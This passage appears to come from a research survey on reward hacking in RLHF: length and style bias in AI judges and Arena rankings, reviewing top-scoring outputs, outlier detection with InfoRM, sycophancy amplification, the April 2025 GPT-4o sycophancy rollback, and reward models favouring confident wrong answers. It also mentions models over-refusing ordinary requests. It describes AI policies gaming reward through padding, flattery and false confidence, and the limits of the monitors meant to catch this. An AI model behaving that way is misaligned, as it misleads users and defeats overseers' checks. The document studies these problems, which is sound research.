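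Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term represents the effect of the length difference, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference and the tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability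 for each instruction and average the results.

Suppose a model equals the baseline in everything but length, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. The tanh of 1 is 0.76, so the length term is 0.61 and the predicted win rate is 65%. If the length term were zero, the predicted win rate would be 50%.

After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

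If the increase in similarity between the two rankings is real, it suggests that the judge overvalued length relative to people. Removing the effect of length should have made the rankings less similar if the Arena voters had liked length as much as the judge did. The result doesn't show whether people's own preference for length was justified. The Arena ranking came from human votes, and Dubois and colleagues note that those votes probably contained biases too.

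Dubois and colleagues treat length as a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from the model to the judge's preference. Setting the length term to zero removes every effect that passes through length, including the benefit of information that only fits in a longer answer. The human study by Hu and colleagues offers a rough check. The enhanced answers had a length-controlled win rate of 49.4%, which implies no advantage, yet people preferred them to answers of similar length 58.9% of the time. The correction seems to have removed a difference in quality that people could still see. For the detailed answers, the length-controlled rate was much closer to the human one, at 54.1% compared with 56.0%.

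The correction can also give short answers too much credit. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the win rate was 25.9% with length control, compared with 3.7% without it. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

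### Style terms in Arena's rankings

LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, applied the same idea to human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024), which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, then normalised the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates each model's strength and each style feature's coefficient together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

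The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, a lead of one standard deviation in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The same lead in lists raises it to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent benefit of lists was associated with the greater length of answers containing them.

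Small effects on individual votes produced large changes in rank. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, and that some things, such as a written-out chain of reasoning, can make an answer both longer and better. The correction may also err in the other direction. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compares battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and notes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks but also Claude's tendency to refuse too many requests. Refusals are short and the regression has no term for them, so the length coefficient may absorb some of the voters' dislike of refusals. The correction would then partly offset the penalty a model receives for refusing.

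Arena still maintains style control in 2026. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source release of its ranking code, includes an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard. In August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the default on at least some others. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

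Arena's original method uses one length coefficient for all models, so it can't distinguish useful length from padding. Suppose one model's extra text is useful and adds 0.4 to its score in the regression, while another's is padding and adds 0.1. If the shared coefficient removes 0.25 from each, the first model keeps only 0.15 of the 0.4 its useful text added, and the second loses 0.15 more than its padding added.

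Without the correction, the 0.1 gain from padding would remain, and developers would have a reason to add more. Developers do tune models for voters. In an April 2025 statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that an experimental Llama 4 model had been customised for human preference. The statement includes no estimate of how much of that model's rating came from style.

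### Same content, different length

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to compare answers that contain the same information at different lengths, such as the two pasta answers. If raters chose the padded answer more than half the time, extra facts could not be the reason. A second set of pairs, equal in length but different in content, would show how much people value information when it doesn't come with more text.

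*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes both kinds of pair as training data for reward models, not as a test of human judgement. Hu and colleagues' tripled answers are also close to the right design, since only the length changed, but a language model judged them. In their human study, either length and content changed together or the lengths were roughly matched. Neither work reports how people judge answers that differ only in length.

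Agreement among raters would not settle the matter either, because a shared preference can be wrong where there is a fact to check. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and reported a bias in favour of some answers with factual errors.

Formatting needs a different test, because a numbered list may be more useful than a paragraph with the same content, which would make a preference for the list legitimate. Researchers could measure whether readers find the right step faster or make fewer mistakes when they follow the instructions. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, which opened in June 2026, already counts some signals other than votes, such as whether users download the files an agent produces and whether they have to try again.

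## The case for reviewing the highest-scoring outputs

Deciding whether extra text helps a reader takes careful judgement, and training produces far more answers than experts can read. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one run in which the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and went through the prompts twice, producing 160,000 answers. At six minutes per answer, one person reading full time would need about eight years to read them all and could read 400 in a week.

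An overseer with one week has good reasons to spend it on the 400 highest-scoring answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so a mistake that earns a high score is likely to spread. A trick that adds 20 points also puts answers at the top, where the reviewer will find them. A random sample of 400 answers has about a two-in-three chance of missing a trick that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

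### How training weights high scores

Training with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.2 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes 7.4 times larger.

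Zhang and colleagues use this solution to work out which scoring errors do the most damage. They express an answer's true quality as its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy reward also runs evenly from 0 to 1 but may put the answers in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers with proxy score $u$, the mean true quality after training is a weighted average:

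$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt}$$

The weight $w$ grows exponentially with the proxy score, so the highest-scoring outputs get the most weight. Since quality is a rank, the result is also the trained policy's win rate against the starting model. This win rate begins at 50%. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so we can compare different proxies at the same distance from the starting model. The table applies the formula to four proxies.

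| Order in which the proxy ranks answers | β = 1 (KL 0.04) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58% | 90% | 98% |
| Top 10% reversed | 58% | 89% | 92% |
| Top half reversed | 56% | 60% | 52% |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 47% | 64% | 97% |

When the proxy reverses the order of the top half of answers, the win rate rises and then falls as training gets stronger, which is over-optimisation. Strong training still gets within a point of the best possible result when the proxy reverses the bottom 90% instead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward answers, and that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly.

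Their conclusion depends on how strong the training is. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, reversing the bottom 90% causes a loss of 26 points, compared with one point for reversing the top 10%.

The theorem also supports top-score review less directly than it seems, because the "high-reward region" is defined relative to the starting model's scores. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, 99% of the trained policy's answers score as high as the starting model's top 10%. Nearly all of its answers are therefore in the high-reward region, and the theorem gives no reason to review the top 1% of them first. The case for top-score review is stronger while training continues, because the current top-scoring answers show what the policy will write more often later.

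The theorem also assumes that the proxy reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. Under this assumption, if the short and padded pasta answers are equally good, the padded one can't score 0.2 higher. The theorem therefore covers reward models that score quality inaccurately, but not ones that add points for length.

### Telling excellent answers from great ones

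Zhang and colleagues apply their result to the design of reward models, not to human review. They replace the learned reward model with a *rubric*, a prompt-specific list of yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checks each answer against it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

A first rubric often can't separate two strong answers. One prompt describes a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision, and asks for the likely diagnosis. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both name cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compares the answers and revises the rubric to require a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentions it, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. The full method repeats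 this step with the two answers that score highest under each new rubric.

The strong answers have to come from other models, because the policy (the model in training) rarely writes any. An ordinary reward model can learn the wrong features from them. On medical questions, training against a reward model trained on the policy's own answers gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. HealthBench is a benchmark with criteria written by experts. When the researchers added pairs from Gemini to the reward model's data, the win rate rose to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score barely changed, at 0.303. They suspect that the added pairs taught the reward model superficial features that raise the judge's ratings.

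In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base against rubrics of increasing refinement. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting answers with those from Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from 16 leading models.

| Rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
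|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

The two single-pair rubrics provide the best test of the theory that accuracy at the top matters most. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. On strong answers, the great-pair rubric agreed 45.8% of the time and the good-pair rubric 42.2%. On weak answers, the great-pair rubric did slightly worse, at 66.7% compared with 67.9%. Training against the great-pair rubric still gave win rates three to four points higher in all three domains, as the theory predicts.

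The diverse pairs gave the best training results even though their accuracy on strong answers (47.9%) was slightly lower than that of the four great pairs (49.2%). With 1,000 prompts, this difference could be chance. All these figures count ties as errors, so a result below 50% doesn't mean a rubric did worse than guessing. The figures do suggest that strong answers are hard to rank, and an expert who reads only the top-scoring answers would face the same difficulty.

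In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial or single-pair rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on rubrics from four diverse pairs declined much later.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge couldn't affect the comparison. But this design, like the gold reward model of Gao and colleagues, counts the judge's biases as quality. The judge was instructed to ignore length, and the gains on HealthBench are partly independent evidence. However, rubrics can favour longer answers, so even those gains may be partly due to length.

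### Rare exploits and the tail of the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward $U$ as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. It shows that whether rare, large exploits can defeat a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

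$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for example, the error is heavy-tailed. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 answers, and one above 100 occurs once in a million. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 occurs about once in $10^{23}$ answers.

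If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its mean reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence. For example, if rewards follow the $1/x^3$ rule and a policy increases the share of answers scoring above 100 from one in a million to one in 100, the mean rises by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the policy instead raises the share scoring above 10,000 to one in 10,000, the mean rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.002. If rewards were normally distributed, the mean could rise by at most 0.4 at the first divergence and 0.06 at the second.

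If the extra reward is all error, true quality hardly changes, because at least 99% of the answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. It is the ideal case for reviewing the highest-scoring outputs, because the exploits would fill the top of the ranking. Their proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

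Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a simpler process, keeping only answers that score above some threshold, which resembles what a reviewer does. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, it accounts for most of the high scores as the threshold rises, and the remaining answers end up on average no better than a random selection. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, the remaining answers keep getting better, so a reviewer of the top scores would mostly read excellent answers.

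To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and so were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. They also used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers would gain only 0.026 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

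These results are consistent with light tails. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the reward and not its error, and no search can cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. For these two models, the results still weaken the argument that the highest-scoring outputs will contain enormous exploits.

### Why length strains the independence assumption

The reassuring results about light tails require the error to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice. In their counterexample, true quality is normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero. Yet as the score threshold rises, almost every answer above it is a middling one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues put the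 average quality of these answers at 0 in the limit. The calculation actually gives 1, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to pass the threshold, but in either case quality stops improving.

Length also breaks independence, but without extreme scores. The reward model's bonus for length rises with the answer's true quality while extra text is useful, and keeps rising once further text makes the answer worse.

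This kind of dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall during training, even though light-tailed, independent errors should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies optimised for high error may also pick up features that people dislike. Their other possible explanations include heavier tails in the reward models Gao and colleagues used.

Light-tailed errors are unlikely to produce a few enormous scores, but they can still add a small bonus to most answers. A bonus for length has about as light a tail as an error can have, because the limit on answer length also limits the bonus. Yet length explained most of the reward gain in the WebGPT experiments of Singhal and colleagues.

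### Finding answers that look unusual

An exploit that doesn't score unusually high might still look unusual. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, search for such answers with a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each prompt and answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, called a *latent representation*, and predicts the reward from this list alone. Training aims to maximise

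$$I(S; Y) - \lambda\, I(T; S \mid Y)$$

where $T$ is the text, $S$ its representation, $Y$ the human preference and $I$ mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the representation for predicting preferences. The second penalises it for keeping other details of the text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Miao and colleagues then measure how far each of the trained policy's answers lies from the starting model's answers in this space:

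$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The vector $\mu$ is the average representation of the starting model's answers, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how those representations vary. A difference adds more to the distance in directions where the starting model's answers vary less, so a shift of 5 adds a lot where their standard deviation is 1 and little where it is 10. If the representations are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would lie as far out, and use the share of flagged answers to track hacking during training.

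This method detects outliers by their representation instead of their score, so it can flag an answer anywhere in the ranking. Miao and colleagues tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to label hacked answers. In these representations, the hacked answers were consistently far from the starting model's answers, while the policy's normal answers stayed close to them. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and then rose sharply, and stopping training at that point gave better results than using a KL penalty. However, outliers in a standard reward model's representations did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so an overseer would need InfoRM or a similar model.

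GPT-4's instructions covered severe repetition, overcautious refusals of ordinary questions, and extensive drift from the topic. The problems in the published examples are easy to spot. One policy, asked about weird Christmas traditions, listed a few and then added a long string of good wishes, including advice to "stay curious". Another answered a question about soil for cacti and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

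The labels did not cover flattery, confident tone, heavy formatting or mild padding. GPT-4 would probably have labelled an answer with one compliment and a closing line as normal, and the answers labelled normal were not outliers. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. This is evidence that InfoRM gives less reward for length, but it does not show that its outlier test detects padding.

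The test is also poor at detecting small shifts that affect every answer. If padding moves all of a policy's answers by one standard deviation along one of 128 dimensions, the flagged share rises only from 1% to about 1.2%, according to the chi-squared calculation.

An overseer who reads both the top-scoring answers and InfoRM's outliers therefore assumes that exploited answers either score unusually high or look unusual compared with the starting model's. The padded pasta answer may do neither, because it scores 0.2 points more than the short version and the starting model already wrote plenty of answers that open with a compliment and close with "I hope this helps!"

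## Whether agreement, confident tone and formatting raise scores as length does

The padded pasta answer is longer than the plain one, and it also praises the user and tells them they are right. Reward models can give higher scores for these features too. In recent tests, agreeing with a user's mistake raised the score on some questions and lowered it on others, while a direct, confident tone raised it on nearly all of them. The evidence on formatting is weaker and mixed. Most of these tests measured only reward model scores, so they show what training would encourage but not how strongly a trained policy would adopt it.

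### Agreement in the preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed hh-rlhf, a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, to see which properties of an answer made people more likely to choose it. People chose answers that matched the user's beliefs more often, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds, in its summary of this work, that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

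The finding resembles the length result on WebGPT, where longer answers won slightly more than half of the comparisons. How much such a tendency changes a policy depends on the reward model and the strength of training.

### From a small bonus to a common behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy more agreeable. They start from the same ideal solution as Zhang and colleagues, which weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. The share after training, $p'$, then follows from

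$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for its inverse). Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers agree with the mistake, and agreement adds 0.2 points to otherwise identical scores. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $m_1$ is 7.4 times $m_0$, so this small gain raises the share of agreeing answers from 10% to 45%.

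The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when the starting model almost never agrees, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification then effectively disappears. That holds for moderate training, where $\beta$ is 0.1 and the same bonus raises the share of agreeing answers from 1 in 1,000 to 0.7%. But when $\beta$ is 0.02, the ideal solution raises it to 96%. Real training may stop well short of this, partly because the model seldom produces the agreeing answers it would need to learn from.

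A few extreme scores can also matter more than the average. In one of the paper's counterexamples, every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally much more. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree, and one correction in 100 scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections 0.03. With $\beta$ at 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 70%. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it cuts their share to below 1%, because the exponential factor gives the rare high-scoring corrections most of the weight. The opposite can happen if a handful of agreeing answers score very highly. The difference in average score reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is weak.

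The scores come from human comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Log-odds weight one-sided results heavily. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of comparisons overall, but they score 0.08 points lower on average than the corrections. So even if raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not, the reward model may not give agreeing answers higher scores on average.

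### How often agreement scores higher

To measure whether agreement raises scores, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and pressured the model to give a wrong answer. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure". In others the user challenged an earlier answer by asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

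Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rates were similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The correction scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all of them could show no reward for agreement even if training made the policy more agreeable on about a third.

The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, sampling more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake. On the remaining prompts, it made a correction more likely. A Llama 3 model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT model it started from.

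The same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, so the best-of-N result mainly shows that gaps measured on answers written for the test carry over to ordinary answers. The PPO result is more independent, but it compares two versions of a single model.

The rate of 30–40% is also less certain than it looks. The instruction to support the user probably made answers warmer and less hedged as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also have no wrong answer. In one of the three randomly chosen prompts for which they publish the full distribution of scores, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The three distributions are skewed to different degrees, and three prompts are too few to establish whether agreement usually adds a little to every agreeing answer or a lot to some of them.

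### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate answers to their own prompts.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on those ratings while training an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered users, validated their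 doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The thumbs signal was one of several changes. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had seemed beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the mix of signals can do this. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5 (OpenAI has not given the real values in either post). If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.06 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.02. With $\beta$ at 0.02 and flattery in 10% of the starting model's answers, the ideal solution has flattery in 0.6% of answers under the first mix and 23% under the second.

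The update passed most of OpenAI's checks before release. Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for deployment tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test was ill-suited to detecting sycophancy because OpenAI's A/B metrics include the same thumbs ratings that the new reward signal used.

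Several expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test results and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

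These accounts fit a slight shift in many answers better than a few large exploits. The testers sensed a change in tone but couldn't name a fault, and the aggregate results improved or held steady. But the posts contain no reward scores, so they don't show how the gain was spread. The harm may have been concentrated in a small share of conversations, such as those with people in distress, even if the change in tone was general.

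### Agreement and length in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues found in their mathematics test that several newer reward models had overcorrected for length. They also tested the same five models for the effects of agreement and confidence. Four of the models score close to the best open reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model.

The table's length column shows the change in how often the reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was wordier. The hedging column shows the same change when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The last column shows how often the reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions it got right without the suggestion.

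| Reward model | Wordier correct answer | Hedged correct answer | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34 points | −9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −12 points | −31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −14 points | −23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25 points | −23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −8 points | −27 points | 31% |

Agreement is still a problem. Even the best of the five models favored the user's mistake on about a quarter of the questions it otherwise got right. The rates also varied by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B's rate was 12% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, and 51% on school mathematics.

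These percentages measure how often the ranking changed, so they do not give the size of the bonus. Suppose that, without a suggestion, correct answers lead by anything from 0 to 2 points, with every lead equally likely. A bonus of 0.5 points for agreement on every question would then change the top answer on 25% of them. A bonus of more than 2 points on a quarter of the questions, and none on the rest, would also change 25%. Fein and colleagues report no distribution of score differences for this test that would show whether the gain was small and widespread or large and limited to a minority of prompts.

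Agreement was also hard to remove, because it is often useful. A user who suggests an answer may be right, so the suggestion is useful evidence when a reward model is uncertain. The researchers looked for a single direction in each model's internal activations that represented agreement, and subtracted it. On a set of reasoning tasks from BigBench, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had got wrong, its rate of agreeing with correct suggestions also fell, from 57% to 17%.

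The same paper's results on length are easier to compare with the 2023 experiments than the figures from *PIKA* are, because they use the same kind of statistic. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts and correlated length with score within each prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had measured averages of 0.55 to 0.72, although their answers came from a different model. When Fein and colleagues pooled the answers to all prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.32, about three times the within-prompt figure. The pooled figure in *PIKA* may therefore overstate how much length matters when a reward model compares answers to the same question.

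The table's penalty for wordiness doesn't contradict this, because the wordy answers were rewrites that had been deliberately lengthened. Among ordinary answers to school mathematics problems, length and score were almost unrelated in all four newer models, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.03. The penalty seems to apply mainly to the lengthened answers.

### Confident tone

Reward models favour confident wording far more consistently than they favour agreement. Fein and colleagues gave each model two versions of the same answer, one beginning with "The answer is" and the other with a hedge. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got right, it scored the direct version higher in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This preference is reasonable because a correct answer is more useful when stated directly.

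Preferring a confident tone becomes a fault when the answer is wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B also scored the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version in 90% to 99% of cases, so it rewarded confidence whether or not the answer was correct. The other models mostly did the same, except that AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on PlausibleQA.

The effect is widespread but not small. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, so on about a fifth of the questions, hedging lowered its score by more than its lead over a wrong answer. A policy trained against such a reward model could gain by sounding sure of wrong answers, and would sometimes score higher with a confident wrong answer than with a hedged correct one.

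In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2025) attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how reward models' scores changed. Fein and colleagues simplified the scale to low, medium and high, and checked whether reward models gave their highest scores to "high" mainly when the answer was correct. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and zero for DeBERTa. The better reward models therefore tended to favour high confidence when it was justified, but only weakly.

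The preference for a confident tone was easier to remove than the preference for agreement. Subtracting one direction from the activations reduced the average accuracy penalty for hedging from 23 points to about zero. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, so this preference evidently wasn't needed to tell better answers from worse ones.

How much a policy can gain from this preference depends on how often it hedges before training. If the starting model hedges in 5% of its answers and hedging lowers an answer's reward by a full point, removing all hedging raises the mean reward by only 0.05. Padding can raise the mean more, because almost any answer can be made longer. Those 5% may be the answers in which doubt was most justified, so a small rise in the mean could hide a serious loss of honesty. Fein and colleagues did not train policies, so they did not measure how much hedging would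 disappear in practice.

### Formatting

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested formatting along with the other features on two reward models from 2024, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM. Each test compares a plain answer with a version that shows the feature. The results are in Cohen's *d*, the average difference between two groups divided by the spread of the values. A positive number means the feature raised the score.

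| Feature | Skywork (2024) | ArmoRM | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

The Skywork model gave lower scores for every feature, and both models strongly penalised sycophancy, which conflicts with much of the evidence above. But each of these figures rests on two or three pairs of answers, too few to outweigh the thousands of questions that Fein and colleagues used for agreement and confidence. With so few pairs, a large *d* may only mean that the pairs happened to give similar results. Nadaf describes the built-in probes as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends larger sets.

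Nadaf's other measurements also conflict with the probes. He extracted directions for six concepts from the Skywork model's activations and added each one to see how the score changed. The agreement direction raised the reward most steeply, although the same model had penalised sycophancy in the probes. The directions for confidence and hedging also raised it. As these concepts are near opposites, the directions probably share a more general property that the model scores highly, such as fluency, and are weak evidence of how it scores the concepts they are named after.

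For formatting, the probes show at most that two reward models can treat it in opposite ways. Votes on Arena gave lists only a slight advantage once LMSYS had accounted for length, which suggests that any bonus learned from people's choices may be small. But a small bonus could have a visible effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.03 points for using a list. If the starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.02, the ideal solution raises their share to 53%. The mean reward would rise by only 0.01, so a reviewer would be more likely to notice the lists than the change in the scores.

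### Text that resembles a particular model's

A reward model may also score the general style of one language model higher than another's. Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of each of ten models by comparing the model's probability for the text with the median for the other nine. They correlated this measure with the reward for 4,800 answers that 24 models had written in response to real users' prompts.

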